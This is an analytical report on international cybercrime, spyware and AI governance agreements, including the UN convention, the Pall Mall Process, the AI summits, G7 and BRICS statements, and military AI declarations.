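If the person directing the agent is an officer in A's intelligence service and A's law authorises the operation, A does not consider the access to be "without right", and the treaty leaves such defences to domestic law. B can charge the officer under its own law and request extradition, but A can answer that the act was not a crime under A's law. A can also refuse to hand over the logs on grounds of national security. Article 60 leaves states' other rights and responsibilities under international law unchanged, so whether A's operation was lawful still depends on the UN Charter and the disputed rules on sovereignty and intervention.

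The treaty therefore requires states to act against criminals but does not restrict the states' own conduct. A government that shelters a ransomware gang and ignores every request for cooperation could be in breach, even if it took no part in the gang's attacks. If its own officers carried out the same kind of attack, it would not be in breach, at least for the attack itself.

The consequences for a breach also look weak. One party can take another to arbitration and then to the International Court of Justice, but any state can opt out of this when it joins, and all three states that have ratified the treaty have opted out. The parties will also review how each of them carries out the treaty. Just Security's *The UN Cybercrime Convention* describes this review as another place to raise Russia's failures to cooperate, though as a way to encourage cooperation rather than to punish.

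### The human rights objections

Critics object first to the treaty's breadth. If a country punishes insulting the president with five years in prison, the insult counts as a "serious crime" under the treaty, and the country's police can ask another state for a critic's emails. Global Network Initiative's *Shaping the UN Cybercrime Convention* criticizes negotiators for deliberately leaving key definitions open.

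The convention's surveillance powers are a further concern, because parties must be able to compel companies to help with live interception and keep it secret. The safeguards are weaker. Parties must respect proportionality and their human rights obligations, but they must provide for review by a judge or another independent body only "as appropriate" and under domestic law. Security researchers also have reason for concern, because states are not required to limit illegal access to cases of dishonest intent, and recognising researchers' legitimate work is only something they "may" do.

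UNODC, the UN office on drugs and crime, says the convention includes human rights safeguards. Article 6 rules out reading it as permission to suppress free expression. In the case of the insulted president, the other state can refuse to help if the insult is not a crime there or if it suspects persecution. These clauses make FDD's fear that the United States would be forced to help Moscow look overstated, particularly while the United States is not a party. Meduza adds that the treaty, unlike a 2016 Russian law, does not require storing everyone's traffic. EU officials say the treaty complements the Budapest Convention. CEPA, another Washington think tank, says the new treaty lacks Budapest's due process requirements, but that claim is too strong because the final text contains proportionality and fair-trial clauses.

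The replies are convincing when a democracy receives a dubious request, but much less so when both governments are repressive. The persecution clause allows a state to refuse a request but does not require it to, and the treaty provides no court where a critic can complain if their emails are handed over.

### Why rivals could agree

According to Walker and Oliveira, access to electronic evidence drove the negotiations and was the main objective of many countries. Police almost everywhere have cases that stall because the messages they need are on a server abroad. Rival governments share that problem, and the preamble reflects this by calling the fight against cybercrime "a responsibility of all States".

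They also had little to lose by agreeing. A government that outlaws ransomware gives up nothing it wants to keep, and it gains powers over its own population that many governments wanted anyway. A state can refuse to help a rival's police if it thinks helping would harm its "essential interests". Poorer states can expect training and technical help. A ban on attacking power grids, by contrast, would require each government to give up an option of its own.

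Both camps could also claim a success, because the democracies kept most of Russia's proposed offences out of the convention and Russia got a UN treaty alongside the Budapest Convention, which it had always disliked. In February 2026 Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, called the new convention the first universal treaty on international information security and said that Russia wants similar agreements on AI, according to TASS's *Russia interested to reach agreements in AI sphere with partners*. An AI treaty on this model would require governments to punish people who misuse AI but would not restrict governments' own use of it.

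## Agreements on hacking tools and AI models built by companies

The cybercrime convention barely covers companies that sell spyware to police forces or whose general-purpose AI models are good at breaking into networks. Governments have dealt with these companies through voluntary texts. Britain and France lead the Pall Mall Process on commercial hacking tools. For AI models, governments have held four summits since 2023, formed a network of government testing institutes and issued several statements through the G7, a group of seven rich democracies that meets with the EU.

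### The Pall Mall Process

Diplomats call the products "commercial cyber intrusion capabilities". The term covers spyware, software flaws offered for sale and hackers for hire. British intelligence estimates that about 100 countries have bought them, according to Panagiotopoulos (2026), in *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in London on 6 February 2024. In the founding declaration, posted by the British government as *The Pall Mall Process* (2025), participants acknowledged a need for more international action but also for "legitimate and responsible" use of the tools. Google, Microsoft, Apple and Meta joined, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Pall Mall Process to Define Responsible Commercial Cyber Intrusion*. Martin (2026), in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*, points out that the firms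 whose products had been linked to abuses were absent.

A second conference, in Paris in April 2025, produced *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025). Its supporters warn that, beyond harming the victims of spyware, a growing market for intrusion tools could put destructive ones in the hands of criminals and lead to "unintentional escalation" between states. They also expect AI to make such tools more widely available and harder to monitor.

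The code is "voluntary and non-binding" and has four pillars:

- Accountability: when licensing exports, states consider the risk that the buyer will use the tool for internal repression. They license it only for a specific user and a lawful purpose.
- Precision: states limit their own use to lawful needs, such as national security or serious crime, and prepare a national position on responsible use.
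- Oversight: officials record how they authorise each use, and a court, legislature or other independent body reviews the government's use.
- Transparency: states define a process for deciding what to do about software flaws they discover, and encourage companies to publish their own disclosure procedures.

Italy is one of the code's supporters. Suppose an Italian firm wants to sell phone spyware to a foreign interior ministry. Under the code, Italian officials should consider whether the ministry is likely to spy on dissidents, and should name the ministry as the only permitted user. If they approve the sale and the software later turns up on a journalist's phone, the code provides no way to hold Italy to account. Much of the wording is also very tentative. 17 of the 47 listed practices begin with the word "Exploring", including the one on excluding irresponsible sellers from government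 contracts.

The conference drew 45 states and international organisations, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *Pall Mall Process* (2025). By the end, 21 governments had backed the code, which the ministry presented as a response to a "shared threat". The number rose to 25 by 25 April, including the United States but not Russia or China, and later reached 27. Some supporters, such as Italy and Luxembourg, host spyware companies, and others, such as Poland and Greece, have had spyware scandals at home. Israel and India, where important sellers are based, have not joined. Neither has Spain, whose absence Alexandra Paulus of the German research institute SWP described to Panagiotopoulos as "striking".

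Paulus sees the small membership as deliberate, a like-minded group making progress on a narrow problem. But the process covers only tools that companies sell, not spyware that governments build themselves. Lawfare argues that it should cover those tools too, and that the standard for "responsible use" is unclear. Some participants complained to Britain and France that the two countries wanted to restrict other states' access while promoting their own spyware industries. That complaint has some force, because a state with a capable intelligence service gives up little by making commercial spyware harder to buy, while a poorer state may have no alternative. The lawyer Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN special rapporteur, objects that the code normalizes spyware by anticipating its use.

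### What followed in 2026

Britain and France now run quarterly workshops for the code's supporters. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, published the *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls* to help them (Brockmann, 2026). On 11 November 2026, the process also produced guidelines for companies that develop, sell or finance hacking tools. Under these guidelines, companies should vet customers, control access, watch for abuse, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk, but they need only "consider" remedies for victims.

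Only 14 of the 43 countries at the meeting endorsed the guidelines, including the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Italy and Japan. The guidelines carry no penalties, so any pressure on companies has to come from governments, as buyers and as licensers of exports. France's foreign ministry said that "a voluntary code is not, however, an optional code". Campaigners had wanted more, including mandatory "kill switches" to disable a tool remotely, according to Starks (2026), in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*.

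Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, told Starks that countries are taking measures at home but that there is no clear way to track them. This makes it hard to tell whether the code has changed what any government buys. Paulus doubts that governments will accept any accountability mechanism, because those with weaker intelligence services consider commercial tools important to their security.

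Controls on hacking tools are hard to apply to general-purpose AI models. Export officials can stop a shipment of spyware because it is designed for intrusion and someone has to sell it. A general-purpose model is not designed for intrusion, which is also why the cybercrime convention's article on hacking tools does not cover it.

### Four AI summits

Governments discussed AI models built by companies at a summit at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023. Each of the four summits so far has ended in a non-binding declaration.

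| Summit | Cyber misuse in the text | Who signed | Notable refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | An area of particular concern, alongside biotechnology | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | None among the leading AI powers |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ministers single out other severe risks; companies promise to protect unreleased models | 27 countries and the EU for the ministers' statement; 16 companies for separate commitments | China's government |
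| Paris, February 2025 | Safety and security in general terms | About 60 countries, including China and India | The United States and Britain |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Secure and trustworthy AI as a basis for wider use | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, China and Britain | None among the leading AI powers |

The Bletchley Declaration is the clearest example of an agreement that treats AI as a shared risk. The United States and China both signed its warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", intentional or not. They agreed that many of the risks are international by nature and call for cooperation, but neither promised to restrict its own AI development.

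Companies made the most concrete promises, at the Seoul summit. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, 16 developers agreed to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. They also agreed to guard unreleased models against theft, which matters for cyber security because a thief can run a stolen model without its safeguards. The Chinese company Zhipu AI signed even though its government did not sign the ministers' statement. However, each company sets its own threshold and judges whether its models exceed it. The ministers singled out the risks of models helping with chemical and biological weapons and evading human oversight.

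The Paris summit shifted the emphasis to inclusion, sustainability and economic opportunity. Britain refused to sign, partly because it thought the text did not deal sufficiently with harder questions of national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, warned there against excessive regulation. The New Delhi summit continued in the same direction, focusing on access to AI and its benefits and leaving security measures largely to voluntary action. That brought the United States and Britain back as signatories, but the text contained less on cyber attack than the one they had signed at Bletchley.

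### The network of government institutes

After Bletchley, several governments set up institutes to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In November 2024, ten members formed an international network in San Francisco. It included Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, but not China.

The names have since changed, along with the summits. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, with more emphasis on crime and national security. The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a few months later. The network is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

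Its members have run joint tests, mostly to learn how to test:

- In November 2024 they tried out common methods on one of Meta's open models, covering general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages.
- In a second exercise, they compared how well models' safeguards held up in ten languages.
- In July 2025 they tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyber security.

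In the agent tests, the institutes said they were more interested in problems of method than in what the models could do. This work is useful because two governments cannot compare warnings if one gives a model ten attempts at a task and the other gives it a hundred. But it falls far short of a system in which members jointly examine each new model before release. The institutes depend on developers for access to models, and an institute that discovers a dangerous capability does not have to tell the others.

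Some members also cooperate in pairs. Canada and Britain renewed an AI security partnership on 13 October 2026, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026).

### The G7 and the Paris Declaration of 2026

The G7's statements on AI and cyber security became more frequent in 2026. In October 2025, its Cyber Expert Group, which brings together officials from finance ministries and central banks, encouraged governments to monitor AI and deal with the cyber risks it may pose, according to HM Treasury (2025). At their summit in Evian in June 2026, G7 leaders assigned finance officials, regulators and cyber security experts to assess how frontier models could affect financial stability. They also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries access to advanced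 American models, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026).

On 20 October 2026, G7 digital ministers discussed the security of frontier models, and France, as chair, issued a statement. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the statement in detail. The statement lists malicious cyber activity among the main forms of misuse, alongside chemical, biological and radiological weapons. It also says that G7 members need to coordinate how they share information on risks and incidents. One option was a high-level group to connect the G7's four existing channels on digital, cyber, financial and diplomatic matters, but ministers did not decide to create it.

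France called the risks "inherently global" in that statement, but the proposed answer was coordination among like-minded states. The same tension appeared three weeks later, when G7 foreign ministers warned that malicious actors could use AI for cyberattacks and crime, according to Haberler's *G7 dışişleri bakanları Paris'te yapay zeka yönetişiminde güvenliğin altını çizdi* (2026). The Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office's *Joint declaration following the G7 Foreign Ministers' Meeting in Paris* (2026) also condemns China for supplying weapons and components for Russia's war. Governments understandably don't want to share what they know about attack capability with a country they accuse of arming their enemy, but a warning system built on the G7 leaves out many of the states exposed to the danger.

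On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed a separate text, which the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) reproduces. The governments included Britain, Canada, France and Japan, and the companies included Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The United States did not sign, although an American delegation was meeting other countries' foreign ministers in the same city that day. China and Google did not sign either.

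This declaration is more specific than the summit texts. The signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. Developers promised mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training. Governments, researchers and developers committed to "information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". The sentence on how that would work is much weaker, because in it they only "recognize the value" of sharing timely information on serious cyber incidents and early signs of serious harm, and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". They named no body to receive a warning and set no deadline for sending one.

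### The evidence of late 2026

On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, though not novel. It said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

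The UK AI Security Institute then published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) on 1 December. A cyber range is a simulated network for testing attacks. The two OpenAI models compromised Zero Energy unaided in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded, and no model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until April.

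The test conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A company with an alert security team would be a harder target. But nobody had deliberately planted a way in, and the test conditions do not easily explain the speed of the change since April.

The two reports describe different dangers, and existing agreements address neither well. The attacks that the cyber agency saw often relied on cheap open models or illicitly resold access, so a promise by a few leading developers would not have stopped them. The institute's result concerns what a leading model can do without its safeguards. The Seoul commitments and the Paris Declaration are relevant to that danger because they cover theft, testing and shutdown, but they apply only to the companies that signed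 and depend on those companies keeping their word.

### Who heard about the weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), they named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said they saw no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

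The companies warned the US government about the discovery before they told the public. On 2 December, the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch. The United States also briefed Britain, whose cyber agency confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and that it concerned algorithms in use, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (2026).

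Kenya, for example, is a founding member of the institutes' network. If its central bank relied on the public announcement, it would know that something in common use was weak and that the newer standards were safe. It could start replacing its systems, but it would not know which ones to replace first. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, which would narrow the possibilities a little.

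No agreement in this field clearly required the United States to tell Kenya more. The UN norm on reporting vulnerabilities is voluntary, and the United States could argue that the public already had the remedy. The United States and Britain both support the Pall Mall code, but under it a government needs only a process for deciding what to do about a flaw, and it can decide not to disclose it. Moreover, the code is about the market for intrusion tools, and neither company was selling one.

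Canada, Germany or Japan could make a better political case, because the United States took part in the October meeting of G7 digital ministers, where the chair recorded a need for coordinated information sharing. But a chair's statement summarises a discussion and does not commit members to share information. China would have to rely on whatever incident channel it has with Washington.

The Paris Declaration comes closest, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Britain had signed it less than four weeks earlier. An unexploited weakness is not clearly an "incident", but it could well be one of the early signs of serious harm that the signatories had in mind. They wanted information to pass between companies and "government", among other routes, and the companies arguably did this by telling the US government, even though the United States had not signed. Britain had a stronger reason to pass the warning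 on to the other eight governments, but its information came from an American briefing, and allies do not normally share such material without permission.

A lawyer might instead look for a duty to warn in general international law. In 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships about mines in its waters. The comparison is weak because Albania controlled those waters, while the United States does not control the mathematics that banks around the world use.

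Keeping the details to a small group makes sense, because telling 190 governments which algorithm is weak is close to publishing it, and some of them would use the information to read other people's messages. The United States and Britain, which were told, could do the same, because both have intelligence services that collect foreign communications. Other states have to trust that the two governments are using their head start only to repair their own systems. A modest improvement would be an agreed rule that every government's technical contact receives the name of the affected algorithm, but not the method, by a set date. States could already send such a message through the UN's directory of contact points, but none is required to.

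## The BRICS statement and other AI agreements that leave out military use

Many governments outside the G7 object to small groups of rich countries deciding how to manage the dangers of AI. They would prefer the United Nations to decide, since every state has a vote there. BRICS leaders took that position in a statement on AI governance at their summit in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025. The statement calls for a collective effort on AI risks but leaves out military use, as do many other international AI texts.

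*BRICS to strengthen cooperation in ICTs* (SAnews, 2026) lists eleven BRICS members: Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. India, which chaired the group in 2026, says the members have 49.5% of the world's population.

### The Rio statement

The statement is a set of voluntary guidelines. The BRICS leaders ask for a "collective global effort" with the United Nations at its core, and want to avoid fragmented and duplicated governance "at all costs". They also support every country's right to develop AI and make its own rules for it. These demands are in tension. If one member's rules allow a company to release a model that is good at breaking into networks, the text gives the other members little basis for objecting.

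The guidelines "strictly refer to the use of AI in the non-military domain", which rules out targeting software, autonomous weapons and command systems. It is less clear whether this also rules out cyber espionage, because the leaders did not define "military" and many foreign intelligence services are civilian. But even where the guidelines do apply, they ask for very little:

- Malicious use: the leaders "reaffirm the importance of collectively addressing" the risks. They do not promise any particular measure, or promise to refrain from such uses themselves.
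- Computer attacks: AI systems "should be carefully designed" to help detect and prevent misuse, such as fraud and computer attacks. The leaders do not name anyone who has to do this, though they presumably had developers in mind. A government that orders an attack would hardly call it misuse.
- Artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most intellectual work: research should be ethical and deployment responsible, with economic growth as one of the aims. The danger the leaders describe is that a few actors will control AGI and other countries will come to depend on them. They set no test or threshold, and this passage does not mention accidents or loss of control.
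- Human oversight: the leaders "will prioritize human supervision". This is closer to a promise, but it does not apply to weapons, where it would matter most.

The leaders wrote more about disinformation than about hacking. They warned that fake content could incite "social unrest" and said they would seek tools to flag it quickly, along with guidelines and regulations. Some of these governments treat peaceful protest as unrest, so this passage could help justify more state power. The leaders also called for independent audits to deal with bias. Under the guidelines, an outside auditor might check whether a hiring system disadvantages women, but there is no equivalent check of a model's ability to attack networks.

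The BRICS members' clearest promises are about diplomacy. They "will coordinate efforts" to promote their shared approach in international forums, and they will seek a common position on putting two new UN bodies on AI into operation. Other states can see whether BRICS keeps these promises, but the promises do not restrict how any member uses AI.

### What changed in New Delhi

In September 2025, BRICS (2025) listed the AI statement among the Rio decisions that its ministers were committed to implementing. Foreign ministers repeated the commitment in a May 2026 outcome document, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*. The guidelines assign no tasks and set no dates, so it is hard to tell what implementing the statement would involve.

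The leaders returned to AI in the New Delhi Declaration of 12 September 2026. *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (Zhang, 2026) reports that they recognised "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development. Xinhua's Chinese summary adds that they consider AI vital to a fair and prosperous future, particularly for the Global South, and credited an AI conference in Shanghai with strengthening international cooperation. In Xinhua's summary, the passage is about benefits, whereas the leaders had also discussed risks at length in Rio. They may not have changed their minds, because a declaration that also covers health care and undersea cables has little room for AI, and ministers had endorsed the Rio statement again only four months earlier.

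The leaders dealt with network security separately. SAnews quotes them calling for efforts against malicious software, cybercrime and deepfakes, and for "globally interoperable common rules and standards for supply chain security". They also welcomed the Global Mechanism, the permanent UN body on ICT security. That welcome must be new, because UN members agreed to create the Mechanism four days after the Rio summit closed. It does not commit the group to either side of the dispute over a cyber treaty, on which BRICS members disagree.

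The leaders made more practical proposals about crime. They want customs officers, tax authorities, police and financial intelligence units to share information about money laundering. RIA Novosti also quotes a call for closer cooperation to prevent fraud in cross-border payments.

### The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation and China's proposals

The Shanghai Cooperation Organisation is a regional security group whose ten members include China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Iran. At the group's 2025 summit in Tianjin, leaders affirmed every country's equal right to develop and use AI. This affirmation added little to the Rio statement.

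Six members had gone much further in 2009, when China, Russia and four Central Asian states signed a treaty on information security. Its parties must not carry out information attacks on one another's critical structures, and must help one another protect them. The treaty predates modern AI, but its wording would cover an AI agent that one party sent to shut down another's power grid. It is a rare binding limit on what states do to each other's networks, though it binds only states that already regard one another as partners.

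The treaty has no inspections, and its parties settle disputes by consultation. The threats it covers include information that harms another state's political system or its "spiritual, moral and cultural" life. Western governments reject that idea because it treats criticism of a government as something like an attack. China, Russia and several partners proposed similar ideas to the UN in 2011 and 2015 as a voluntary code of conduct, but the General Assembly never adopted it.

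China has addressed military use in a text it wrote alone, the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. In it, China asked all countries, especially major powers, to be prudent and responsible in developing and using military AI, but did not define prudence.

In July 2025, China published an action plan on AI governance and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, to be based in Shanghai. The plan is mostly about innovation and helping developing countries, but it also covers risk assessment and sharing information about threats. A body that warned every member about newly discovered software flaws would be useful to countries outside the G7, but its members would have to trust that Chinese agencies were not exploiting the flaws first. That concern is reasonable because China has required technology companies since 2021 to report flaws in their products to its industry ministry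 within 48 hours. Other states have similar concerns about the US and British governments.

### The same exclusion elsewhere

Other international texts on AI also exclude military use. In 2024, the United States and China each sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on AI that covered only the non-military domain. The Assembly adopted both by consensus.

| Text | Legal force | What it leaves out |
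|---|---|---|
| American-led UN resolution on safe AI, March 2024 | Not binding | Military AI |
| Chinese-led UN resolution on AI capacity-building, July 2024 | Not binding | Military AI |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Binding law in the EU | Systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |
| Council of Europe AI convention, September 2024 | A treaty, binding on states that ratify it once it is in force | National defence; also national security, if a party chooses |
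| BRICS Rio statement, July 2025 | Not binding | Military AI |
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel, August 2025 | A mandate for two bodies, with no duties for states | Military AI |

The Council of Europe's convention requires its parties to make sure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU signed it on the day it opened for signature. Article 3 excludes national defence from the convention. For national security, a party "shall not be required" to apply the convention, on the understanding that it still respects international law and its own democratic institutions. A government can therefore choose whether to apply the convention to a domestic intelligence service that uses AI to rank suspects, but it has no such choice about its army.

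The EU AI Act is a law, not an agreement between rivals, but governments elsewhere study it as a model. Article 2 exempts AI systems supplied or used "exclusively" for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity", so the exemption covers private contractors as well as defence ministries. A system loses the exemption if the contractor later sells it to a police force.

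The General Assembly created the two UN bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts and produces an annual report summarizing research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Governments and others discuss these matters at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. The Assembly confined both bodies to the non-military domain, so the panel could arguably report on how well AI finds flaws in hospital software but could not easily examine how a navy uses the same ability.

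### Why drafters leave defence out

European rules on AI leave out military use largely for legal reasons. The Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 excludes national defence from the Council's remit, and the EU's treaties make national security the sole responsibility of each member state. EU legislators also said that international law is a more suitable framework for AI in the use of lethal force.

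The UN and BRICS both discuss military matters, so a lack of legal authority does not explain why their texts exclude military uses of AI. The General Assembly discusses disarmament every year. In New Delhi, the BRICS leaders expressed concern about the growing risk of nuclear conflict and called for a revival of arms control, according to Xinhua's Chinese text of the declaration.

Secrecy explains more of why these agreements leave out military use. Rules for civilian AI work largely through disclosure. The Rio statement asks for transparency about the inputs and outputs of AI models, and the EU requires developers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation for the authorities. If an army disclosed which radar signals its software recognises, its enemies would know which signals to change. Negotiators can protect such secrets, as they have in nuclear inspections, but doing so takes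 years of specialised work, and the officials who negotiate general AI texts often come from digital or foreign ministries.

Leaving out military use also makes it easier to get many states to join. El Ciudadano's *BRICS New Delhi Declaration 2026 (Full version english)* (2026) lists consensus among the group's values. But Russia is at war, India and China have a disputed border, and members disagree about autonomous weapons. In the declaration, the leaders restate their "respective national positions" on the tensions in the Middle East and urge restraint. A military clause in the AI statement would probably have been just as vague, or prevented the group from agreeing on a statement at all.

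Drafters can also reply that military AI has its own forums, including the REAIM summits and the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons. That is a fair defence of any single exclusion, but its overall strength depends on whether those forums produce the limits that the general texts omit.

### One model with two users

The main objection to the exclusion is that civilian and military users often rely on the same model. For example, a disaster agency might use a company's satellite-image model to map floods while an army uses it to look for artillery. An agreement that excludes military use would cover only the agency. If the model misreads an image, the agency may send a boat to the wrong street, while the army may mistake a lorry under a tarpaulin for a gun and kill the driver.

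The overlap is even closer in cyber operations, where attackers and defenders can use the same model to find software flaws. None of the texts in the table cover a military cyber unit's use of such a model. The Rio guidelines might cover a civilian intelligence service, but they don't require it to do anything. European drafters avoided the problem by also excluding national security.

The EU AI Act partly answers the objection, because its civilian rules can improve a model before any army buys it. If the company sells one product to both customers, the product must meet the civilian rules, and the army benefits from the tests. A separate version built solely for the army is exempt. But that version may be based on a general-purpose model that the company also sells in the EU, and the developers of the most capable such models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which can include help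 with cyberattacks.

Civilian rules cannot determine how an army uses a model it acquires, such as how long an officer has to check a proposed target or whether a cyber agent may carry on after losing contact with its operator. They also don't apply to an army that trains its own models. The objection to excluding military use is therefore right about how armies use AI but weaker about how companies build it. A law that sets strict duties for developers but excludes armies might do more for the safety of military AI than a voluntary text that covers armies. The Rio statement is voluntary and also excludes armies.

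### Two readings of the BRICS position

One reading is that BRICS wants developing countries to have a fair say. Criminals can use AI to attack a bank in Addis Ababa as easily as one in Paris, but Ethiopia has no seat in the G7 or in the network of government testing institutes. In Rio, the leaders asked for a meaningful role for developing countries in UN decisions on AI, and warned that technical standards could keep smaller economies out of the market. If AI is a risk to everyone, it is reasonable for everyone to help decide how to manage it. The United States opposes the demand. In September 2025, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the country rejects attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally.

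The statement can also be read as taking a position in the rivalry with the United States. The leaders want easier access to AI's "critical components", and the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China and Russia. In New Delhi they condemned sanctions that lack Security Council approval, partly on the grounds that such sanctions deepen the digital divide. Their support for open-source AI suits Chinese developers, who release many of the leading open models. Moving decisions from the G7 to the General Assembly would also allow other states to outvote the United States.

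The second reading does not fit some members well. India hosted the February 2026 AI summit, whose declaration the United States signed. In May, BRICS ministers congratulated India on the summit and also acknowledged the Shanghai conference. The United Arab Emirates is building data centres with American chips. Neither country has much reason to join a campaign against Washington. Praising a conference in Shanghai is also a much smaller step than joining the organisation that China wants to base there.

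Most passages in the Rio statement serve both purposes, so the wording alone cannot show which mattered more. It helps to look at what the members with advanced AI gave up. China is one of the "few actors" that could end up controlling AGI, yet in Rio it did not promise to share such a system or let outsiders inspect it. Ethiopia loses little from the military exclusion, while China, Russia and India avoid limits on their own military AI. Most of the eleven members have a strong claim to a fair say, but China and Russia already have vetoes in the UN Security Council.

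## Military AI principles among allies and regional groups

Several governments that exclude defence from their general AI agreements have written separate principles for military AI. NATO did so in 2021, the United States and its partners in 2023, and the defence ministers of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in 2025. All three texts are voluntary. They mostly cover how armed forces should build and manage AI, and they don't ban any particular weapon.

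### The US declaration

The United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, at the first REAIM summit. Steene and Jenks (2023) report in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that American officials called responsible military use a "shared challenge". Steene, a Pentagon adviser, helped develop the declaration, and Jenks advises the US Army on the law of war. They stress that the declaration is not legally binding and that it covers payroll software as well as weapons.

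The final version, from November 2023, has ten measures. These seven have the most content:

- Legal review: states take "appropriate steps, such as legal reviews", to keep their use of AI lawful. Reviews are only an example. Steene and Jenks think that training, or a system for reporting violations, could also count.
- Senior oversight: senior officials oversee the development and deployment of high-consequence systems, including weapons. The measure does not cover decisions to use them.
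- Bias: states take steps to minimise "unintended" bias. The qualifier is there because some bias is deliberate, for instance when an army short of air-defence officers wants its promotion software to favour them.
- Records: a state's own defence staff can audit the data and methods behind a system. Outsiders get no such access.
- Training: people who use a system, or approve its use, understand its limits well enough not to accept its recommendations automatically.
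- Testing: systems undergo "appropriate and rigorous" testing throughout their lives.
- Safeguards: states can detect unintended behaviour and respond, for example by switching the system off. The February draft, which Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy* covered at the time, had firmer wording on switching systems off.

Under the other three, states should adopt the principles in their armed forces, take appropriate care and give each system a well-defined use. None of the ten prohibits weapons that pick their own targets.

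The measures are worded as things states "should" do, but the closing paragraph makes a stronger political promise. In it, the endorsing states say they "will" implement the measures and release "appropriate information" about how they do so, although each state decides how much information is appropriate.

### Endorsers and working groups

Thirty-two states had endorsed the declaration by 1 November 2023, and 47 had done so by later that month, according to Vergun's *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023). Nearly 60 had endorsed it by October 2024 (DefenseScoop, *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on 'responsible AI'*, 2024). Not all of them were close American allies. The U.S. State Department (2023) listed Libya, Malawi, Morocco and Singapore alongside most of the expected countries. China, Russia, India, Israel, Brazil and Saudi Arabia had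 not endorsed the declaration as of March 2024, according to The Blaze's *U.S. to hold a meeting with dozens of allies*.

That month the State Department hosted the first meeting of endorsing states, in Maryland. According to GovConExec, 46 endorsing states attended, along with 14 states as observers. They planned three working groups, chaired by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States (Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024)). The groups had a year to work on implementing the measures before a second meeting in 2025.

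After the American administration changed, "the process stopped", according to Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*. In February 2026, Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* also described training and assistance under the declaration as "previously done". Neither article reports a formal withdrawal, but the declaration is voluntary and doesn't require one.

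American policy has also moved away from the declaration's approach. Just Security reports that the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle and allows "any lawful use". Most of what the declaration added was good practice beyond what the law requires, such as training and testing, so a policy that requires only lawful use leaves out much of the declaration's purpose. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student project that UNIDIR commissioned, describes a shift from multilateral leadership to a more isolationist position. It cites the White House's complaint that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome" regulations.

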